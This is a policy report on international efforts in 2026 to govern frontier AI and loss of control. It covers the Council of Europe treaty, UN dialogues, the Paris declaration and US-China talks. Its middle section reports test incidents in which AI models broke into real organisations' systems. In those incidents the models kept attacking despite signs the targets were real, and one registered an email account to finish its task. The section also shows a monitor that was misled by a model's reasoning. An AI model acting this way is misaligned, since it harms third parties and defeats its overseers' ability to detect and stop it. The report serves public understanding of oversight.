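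Signing the convention shows only that a government intends to join, and it must ratify to be bound. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, lists no other ratification. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if four more countries ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until April 2027, because there is a waiting period of at least three months.

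The convention does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities respect international law. The convention would therefore probably not apply to an army or intelligence agency that lost control of an AI agent.

Negotiators disagreed about how the convention should cover private companies, and their compromise leaves much of that decision to each state. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will apply the duties through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

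### How far the duties reach a developer

Suppose a country has ratified the convention and put it into national law, and a company there finds that its new model switches off its monitoring and ignores orders to stop. Several articles bear on the case:

| Article | What the state must do | What this means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ensure adequate transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk | A basis for a law on stopping a model, though the article does not mention shutdown |
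| 9 | Ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Matters mainly once the harm has happened |
| 12 | Promote reliable AI systems, "as appropriate" | Possible security requirements, at the state's discretion |
| 16 | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, including monitoring and, where appropriate, tests before first use | Possible tests for loss of control, with no result at which the company must stop |
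| 16, last paragraph | Assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban | A ban only if the state decides on one |

Article 16 is the most useful of these. A government could reasonably include loss of control among the risks that companies must assess, because a model that nobody can shut down could endanger lives or interfere with an election. But the article measures risk by its effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a model copied itself to another computer and did nothing else, that would be a serious warning, but a state could argue that the model had affected none of the three.

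The convention handles research better than the AI Act does. It exempts work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. In the hypothetical case of an agent that escapes a Californian test and copies files in Lyon, the convention would probably cover the testing if the files contained personal data. However, the EU's declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems and does not mention developing them. European officials would therefore have to rely on the AI Act, and it is disputed whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

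Compliance depends largely on the states themselves, because the convention has no international inspectors, court or fines. Each state must set up an independent national body to oversee its compliance, report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and settle disputes by negotiation.

Supporters of the AI convention can point out that a framework convention is designed to be extended. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer did not limit any chemical, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which did. The parties to the AI convention could likewise negotiate a protocol on frontier models if they wanted one, but they would still not include China, or the United States unless it ratified the convention.

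### The duty to prevent harm across borders

States also have duties under customary international law, which develops from their practice and binds them without a treaty. One of these duties dates back to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, Canada, whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another.

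The duty requires due diligence, which means that a state must take reasonable precautions. A state that has done so is not responsible if harm happens anyway. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these precautions in draft articles: a state should require permission for a hazardous activity, have the risk assessed, and warn and consult the countries that might be harmed. The Commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many experts describe loss of control.

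In the Lyon case, France would have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the danger, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that significant harm followed. The first is easier to prove since the break-ins of 2026, because no government can now plausibly call such an escape unforeseeable. The claim would fail on the third, since a few copied files are hardly significant harm. Any claim would be against the United States, and the developer would owe France nothing under this rule.

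Lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to AI. The Commission's articles cover only harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences". That might include an agent's damage to a power station, but hardly its theft of a database. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of international law on cyber operations, accepts that a state must act when it knows that someone is using its territory for a seriously harmful operation. However, it rejects a general duty to take preventive measures, which matter most with a model that may escape. The British government said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish a specific rule of due diligence for cyberspace.

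An advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice in July 2025 gave some support to those who favour this route. The court found that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this includes regulating private companies. In the court's view, the duty holds even though the harm comes from countless sources in many countries. But the court was applying environmental law, and a judge would have to extend its reasoning to AI by analogy.

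France could not simply sue, because neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The General Assembly could instead request an advisory opinion on AI by majority vote, as it did on climate. The opinion would not be binding, but the court could use it to explain what reasonable care requires of a country where companies train frontier models. At present the duty is more useful as a diplomatic argument than as an enforceable rule.

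### How the UN came to hold a dialogue

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, drafted by the United States, in March 2024. A second, drafted by China, followed in July and dealt with helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. Both resolutions concern civilian uses, and neither is binding.

The American text comes closer to addressing loss of control. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. One could read this as covering a model that ignores its operators, but only once the model is in use, and the text does not call for an end to developing such models.

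In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy in which they promised to create the Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325 settled the details in August 2025, and the President of the Assembly opened the Dialogue in New York a month later, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025).

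The resolution gives the Dialogue seven subjects. The United Nations' list of them includes safe and trustworthy AI systems and the "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of such systems. Governments may discuss these subjects and share what they have learned, but the resolution does not authorise them to negotiate a treaty.

The Assembly can decide by majority vote, and it appointed the Panel's members that way despite American opposition. But it adopted the Compact, both 2024 resolutions and the 2025 resolution without a vote. Any state can demand a vote, so negotiators who want to avoid one usually soften or drop whatever an important state would oppose. This led the United States and China to support the same texts, but it also makes a forum for discussion more likely than one that could bind the countries where companies build frontier models.

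### What the Geneva session produced

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The United States, which opposes global rules on AI, was absent or played at most a marginal role. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call this a political signal to other governments, given American influence over the AI industry.

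Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the safety discussion with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI. A transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, shows that Bogantes Zamora thought the world had enough principles and now needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented". Before the next session, she wanted countries to work on:

- shared terms and comparable classes of risk;
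- incident reports that authorities in different countries can use;
- tests in many languages, because models often behave less safely in those with little digital text;
- steps towards recognising one another's tests and audits.

She also asked for records of who had authorised an AI agent to act and an effective way to withdraw that authorisation. Withdrawing it would help contain an agent that had gone wrong, provided the agent could not get round the withdrawal.

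Another speaker, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys, said that shared terms are hard to establish because rules can use the same word in different ways. His firm had tried to use AI to match the rules of different countries and standards bodies. It found that "transparency" in an ISO standard meant that a company could explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence, so a company could meet one requirement and fail the other. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more hopeful, reporting that a comparison of the G7's Hiroshima code with a framework from Southeast Asia had found far more common ground than gaps.

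Little of this appears among the session's agreed points. The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that no government had to approve. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they found four "areas of emerging convergence":

1. AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
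2. Poorer countries need more computing power, skills and investment.
3. Everyone must respect human rights, and protect children in particular.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The four points roughly follow the meeting's four themes, and the third and fourth overlap with some of the safety proposals. But the theme on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI appears mainly as a wish for "inclusive and interoperable approaches". None of the points mentions loss of control, testing or incident reports.

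The chairs did not need unanimity to write this, but they had promised to reflect both agreement and "the diversity of views expressed", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. They could hardly report convergence on a proposal that some delegations opposed or had not discussed, so the result resembles a text adopted by consensus. The delegations' statements also gave the chairs little agreement to report. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that even human rights divided the delegations. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the large bloc of developing countries that speaks together with China did not mention human rights. According to the same piece, only universal access to AI was likely to produce commitments.

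Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the safety discussion, judged the session more favourably. Their article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), calls Geneva "an important first step" that supplied a roadmap and some common ground on mechanisms. Most of the article is about what the UN should do next. They want the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code. They also want a formal channel for passing the Scientific Panel's evidence to negotiators, and a trust fund to help poorer countries take part. They think developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They were still asking for these measures two months after Geneva, so the session had not settled any of them.

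Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, doubt that further discussion will help much. They argue that researchers have already documented many of the harms and that the Dialogue has no legal authority to hold anyone to account. They want it to set out mandatory disclosures and "enforceable red lines". The criticism is fair, but a forum that threatened enforcement would probably not have won approval by consensus in 2025.

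Governments could still include the safety proposals in the common understandings they are due to agree on in 2027. Those talks will be based partly on the chairs' summary, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A reference to testing or human oversight in the agreed text would be modest progress. The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the process.

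### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter published on 22 September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Three research groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations had signed it when Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the UN. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, a few senior employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Bengio, who now chairs the UN's Scientific Panel with Ressa.

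The letter leaves the choice of limits to governments, but its organisers give examples. Some would restrict what people do with AI, such as using it for mass surveillance, giving it control of nuclear weapons, or passing it off as a human. Two address loss of control directly. One would forbid any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost meaningful control of it. The other would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

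An inspector could partly check the first with a timed test of the developer's cut-off switch. The second is harder to apply, because it depends on what a model can do and on what counts as authorisation. Models did well enough on the British safety institute's self-replication tests in 2025 that a ban might cover models that were already on sale, depending on where governments set the threshold. When AI writes most of a company's code, an engineer who approves a training run with one click may have authorised the improvement without understanding it.

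Advocates answer that these are reasons to start negotiating, since diplomats and engineers would have to settle such details in any agreement. Governments have agreed bans before without first solving every measurement problem. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons, for example, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. A ban on uncontrollable AI would be open to the same kind of cheating if nobody could inspect the laboratories.

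The idea has gained support at the UN, though mostly from people who cannot negotiate for a country. Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities in Geneva, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Civil society groups asked the chairs to include some red lines in their summary, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. Their list covered biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal weapons and help with weapons of mass destruction, but not self-copying or resistance to shutdown. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei named loss of control as a major threat, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

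No government is known to have opened treaty negotiations in response to the call. With less than a month left, the deadline will almost certainly pass without the agreement the call's signatories wanted.

Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that countries need not wait for all 193 UN members to agree on a structure. A group of willing states agreed to ban landmines in 1997, after talks that required consensus had produced only weak limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, but most other countries did, and trade in the weapons shrank. Frontier AI development is concentrated in far fewer countries. According to figures Bogantes Zamora gave in Geneva, American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, so a treaty without those two countries would leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

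## The model break-ins of 2026 and the declarations that followed

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic published an assessment of its own cases in September and found that its models had acted recklessly but had not tried to hide what they did. The models were not hard to stop, so people did not lose control of them in the full sense. The break-ins were still a serious warning, because Anthropic noticed them only weeks or months later.

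Governments responded within about four months with a joint call for control of frontier AI, a Security Council meeting, a declaration in Paris and a summit in Barbados. The Paris declaration names loss of control, and the developers who signed it promised to build ways to shut down their models. No declaration from the four AI summits since 2023 had gone that far. But the American and Chinese governments did not sign it, nor did Google and Meta, and by early December there was little evidence that anyone was carrying it out.

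### How the break-ins came to light

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. Its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. The UN's Scientific Panel examined this case in September. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs. Staff began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and stopped all cyber tests that day. By 24 July they had found three break-ins. They contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

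Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, among records it was assembling for METR in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine at a made-up company and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, they did have access. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

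| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
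| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Decided at first that the internet was a replica, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported the Google case in September. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed another case on 4 August, from a test in which its staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

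Anthropic's cases became public because Anthropic looked for them. The organisations its models had broken into had not noticed the break-ins, and no inspector was in a position to detect them.

### What Anthropic found about intent and concealment

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said that it had told the models they were offline, and that the models treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

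The company now sees two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm.

Much of the evidence comes from reruns in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model without the task history. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the model could do so when it was not already partway through an attack.

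Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, and almost never checked whether it was. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that stopped by itself looks best of the three, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks its stopping may have been luck.

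None of this suggests that the models had a secret aim. Each worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. Two of its other findings are less reassuring. Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. An automated monitor that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the setting as simulated, so a model can mislead its overseers without hiding anything.

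These are a company's findings about its own product, and its pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe. METR has signed an agreement to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and to employees who may share confidential information. In a simulated version of one exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

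### Which authorities had to hear about it

On a plain reading, the law probably did not require the break-ins to be reported to a public authority. Anthropic's July account mentions notices to the affected organisations, to Irregular and to the public repository where Mythos 5 had uploaded its package, but none to a public authority.

California's SB 53 would not have required the break-ins to be reported as a loss of control, because nobody is known to have died or been hurt. The law's rule on deceptive models also fits poorly, because the models hid nothing. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies, because the tests took place before release and people disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models. The European Commission could still ask why the risk assessments for models that Anthropic later sold in Europe missed a test environment with an open internet connection.

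Data protection law may have applied more directly. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk, and a company covered by the EU's rules may have to report that kind of breach to its national authority. But the duty falls on the company whose data the model took, and that company learned of the breach only because Anthropic chose to search its own records and then notified it.

### Warning signs, not loss of control

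Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the UN meetings that followed by saying that the companies "have already lost control of their products" (Aguirre (2026), *Statement*). In an everyday sense he has a point, because agents worked unwatched for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch, some of that time on systems nobody had meant them to be on.

The International AI Safety Report, however, counts an incident as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and Anthropic halted its tests within a day of starting to investigate. According to its July account, none of the three models it had examined by then copied itself elsewhere, deliberately tried to escape or resisted shutdown. In some runs the models tried to end the task, and the January break-in came after a model had been unable to do so. Testers could remove that particular danger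 by giving models a way to give up.

The cases are warning signs because they stayed unknown for so long. The January break-in went undiscovered for more than half a year, and a shutdown switch is useless while nobody knows there is anything to shut down. Mythos 5 also tried to get money for a phone number and, when that failed, found a free email service and registered an account. This resembles unauthorised resource acquisition, the one sign on the Institute for Security and Technology's list that had no labelled case in February. The model did it to finish an exercise, but an agent trying to survive outside its developer's control would need the same skills.

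Anthropic has since deployed a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and it has asked outside testers to adopt a set of practices, including phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. The original prompts contained only the claim and set no limits on where the models could search. Missing limits are also a problem for regulators, because the American agencies' definition of a control incident depends on the limits an operator has set. A company that set no limits could argue that its agent had not broken any.

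### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the first joint response on 21 September. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refer to the break-ins in general terms and declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They make three requests:

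1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

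The third is the most ambitious. In Seoul in 2024, ministers hoped to identify thresholds but never said what would happen when a model crossed one. Under this proposal, governments would meet. But the signatories only want to "explore" the institution, and they leave others to set the thresholds.

The leaders' first request is for mandatory testing, but they address it to companies, which cannot impose a legal duty on themselves. Their request to governments does not include passing a law to require testing. They also set no deadline for any of the three requests.

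At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined the Call (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The latest published count, from a day later, is 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The Call remains open to other leaders.

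Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as absent. Their reasons seem to have differed. France was about to hold its own meeting on the subject at the Security Council, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France, the UK and Japan signed the Paris text in November. The United States, China and India are not on the published lists of signatories for either text.

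### The Security Council meeting

Two days after the Call, the heads of the companies concerned addressed a UN Security Council meeting convened by France. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing, including for loss of control.

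Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took this as an admission that the companies could not prevent a disaster by themselves. He promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, disagreed. He said that worries about controlling AI did not justify pausing work on it or setting up new international structures to restrain it. Aguirre noted that Donald Trump had rejected international governance of AI the day before at the General Assembly.

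China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against dividing countries into technological camps, insisted that each should be free to choose its own AI, and promoted open models. He did not defend American companies or back the European proposals. Open models widen access, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies, so his proposal is hard to reconcile with any plan that relies on developers to shut models down.

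News accounts of the meeting report speeches but no resolution. The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and Kratsios had just objected to any new governing structure. Two American chief executives did publicly ask for international standards at the meeting, while their own government argued against them.

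During that year's high-level week at the UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### The Paris Declaration, read closely

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it a declaration. It is not legally binding, and it is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025.

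According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should focus particularly on misuse and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". The signatories look partly to the Network of safety institutes for common test methods.

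In some passages the signatories "commit" or "agree", and in others they "recognize" or "acknowledge".

| Subject | What the signatories promise | What they soften or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers will implement mechanisms to shut down model operations, including in training and internal use | Covers only operations "within their control"; restrictions and pauses are among the examples |
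| Disclosure | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No date or format |
| Outside testing | Compliance with official safety standards, with independent evaluation | Developers support evaluators "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements |
| Test results | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared repository | No deadline; the contents are only suggestions |
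| Incidents | A general commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning | They see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Monitoring | Nothing firm | Developers recognise the importance of watching for new abilities in real time |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Covers concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
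| Liability | Nothing firm | Governments recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |

The promise on shutdown is the most valuable for loss of control because it covers training and internal use. The summer's break-ins happened before release, when the application of European law is in doubt. The promise is still considerably limited, because the developers did not say when they would use the mechanism, how fast it must work or who would test it. A company could reasonably claim to have kept the promise even if it never tested its mechanism on an agent that resists shutdown.

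An off switch would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents either. Its staff could have ended those runs at any time, but they did not know what was happening. They needed monitoring, and developers promised less about monitoring than about shutdown.

In the passage on incidents, the signatories commit to reporting and early warning and call rapid alert systems "essential", but the terms that follow are weaker. On who should tell whom, they only recognise the value of agreeing on categories and sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents. They have not decided whether they need a new mechanism. Had the text been in force in July, Anthropic would have had no designated body to report to and no deadline for reporting.

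The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, so the strength of this promise depends on national law. It has some substance in the EU, where the AI Act applies. In the United States, the federal practices on containing agents are voluntary, and an American developer may therefore have little to comply with.

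The official versions differ slightly. The Dutch and French texts list verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The discrepancy may be left over from a draft, but verification is the hardest part of any agreement on frontier AI, and no version includes a procedure for it.

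### Who signed in Paris, and who did not

The Canadian list has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch list, published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. In the latest count, Macron told the Bridgetown summit on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

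The United States did not sign, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Neither of the two lists includes Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. They may have preferred a promise to their own government, or objected to something in the Paris text.

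Germany, Spain and the European Commission, which all supported the September Call, are also missing from the Dutch list. Some of them may be among the leaders Macron counted later.

### Bridgetown and the one-year proposal

The last of the four responses was a summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The main concern at the summit was that most countries cannot judge for themselves whether the AI systems they buy are safe.

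At the close, Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that cannot put these into practice alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged members to develop the framework within a year. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near-misses so countries could learn from one another.

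This proposal has a deadline of November 2027, which makes it more definite than the Call for Control, whose signatories wanted only to explore creating an institution. But Guterres cannot hold anyone to that deadline. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and although a Secretary-General can propose talks, member states decide whether to hold them and what to agree to. His successor would have to win over the US government, which had rejected the idea two months earlier.

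The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mostly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reported that participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. News accounts do not list the states that endorsed the Call to Action, so one cannot count its signatories or absentees as one can for Paris.

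Investment in testing matters for safety. In a brief on AI capacity published on the eve of the summit, the UN's Scientific Panel pointed out that models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and recommended that countries test models in their own languages. A regulator in Bridgetown could use such tests to find a model that gives dangerous answers in Bajan, but not to learn what an unreleased agent is doing inside a laboratory in California.

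The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the most concrete demand. An interviewer asked whether a developer should have to pay for its agent's attack on a Barbadian bank, and whether the country needed a "kill switch" to stop using a developer's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both, allAfrica reported, and said that the switch had to be a condition of sale. In Paris, the developers had promised a switch that they would operate themselves, but Mottley wants the customer to have one too. A customer's switch would help a country that no longer trusted a model it relied on, but it would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a computer abroad. Her demand that the developer pay is more relevant to that case.

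### A quick response with large gaps

The declarations came quickly by the standards of AI diplomacy. The Call for Control came two months after OpenAI's disclosure and the Paris text less than four months after it, whereas the thresholds planned in Seoul never appeared. The new texts are more specific than the last two summit declarations, probably because officials now had real events to write about. The term "AI control incidents" entered a diplomatic document only after several companies had reported such incidents.

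OpenAI and Anthropic's signatures in Paris also have some value, because their models carried out the best-documented break-ins and their promise on shutdown applies to their laboratories whether or not the US government approves. Google DeepMind did not sign, but its headquarters are in London and the UK did sign, so a signatory government has at least some power over the company.

However, none of the signatories can compel most of the companies that matter, because those companies are based in the United States or China. If Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers have not signed, the companies that did will bear whatever burdens the promises bring, while several of their strongest rivals will not. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies already make some precautions depend on what competitors do, so their rivals' absence could weaken the promises of the companies that signed.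 Meanwhile, the United States and China have pursued a separate bilateral channel for AI incidents.

The French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the 2025 call for red lines, said that the Paris text had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it has no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are accurate. But a stricter text might well have had fewer signatures, and the American government would presumably not have signed either version. To add pressure, Macron suggested at the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets. Such a condition could affect Google and Meta, which earn a great deal in the signatory countries. The Declaration does not contain one, however, and France would need the EU's agreement to impose it, because the EU sets the rules for selling AI models across its single market.

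### Follow-up by early December

The clearest change since 9 November is in the number of signatures. The shared repository of test results has no known opening date, and no signatory is known to have announced the common framework or a new mechanism for sharing incident reports. Three or four weeks is a short time to set up any of these. Some of the work could start from existing material, such as the OECD's criteria for describing incidents and the American definition of a control incident.

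The September Call has had slightly more follow-up. Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that, according to the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne, the Bridgetown summit had heeded the Call. This is true of the summit's language on human control. No government is known to have begun designing the international institution that the signatories wanted to explore.

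UN members will hold their second dialogue on AI in New York in May 2027, Switzerland will hold its summit in June, and Britain has promised to put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency. The G20 may be the most useful of these forums for the Paris signatories, because the United States and China are both members and Britain, as chair, can put the subject on the agenda.

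## The United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so their governments could do more about loss of control than the dozens that signed the summit declarations. But the agreement does not limit what developers may build. By early December neither government had announced that the channel was open or said who would answer it or which incidents it would cover.

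### What they had agreed before 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

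In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States already had this policy, but China had not said so publicly before. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting, so neither could later deny it. The commitment covers only that decision, so it does not apply to a company's model that escapes from a test, for example. Neither side can check that the other is complying.

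AI returned to the agenda slowly under Donald Trump. Neither government's account of his May 2026 meeting in Beijing explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Fudan University (2026) viewed the visit more favourably, saying it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Asia Times (2026) cited a July Reuters report that official talks on AI were planned.

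### Two versions of the September agreement

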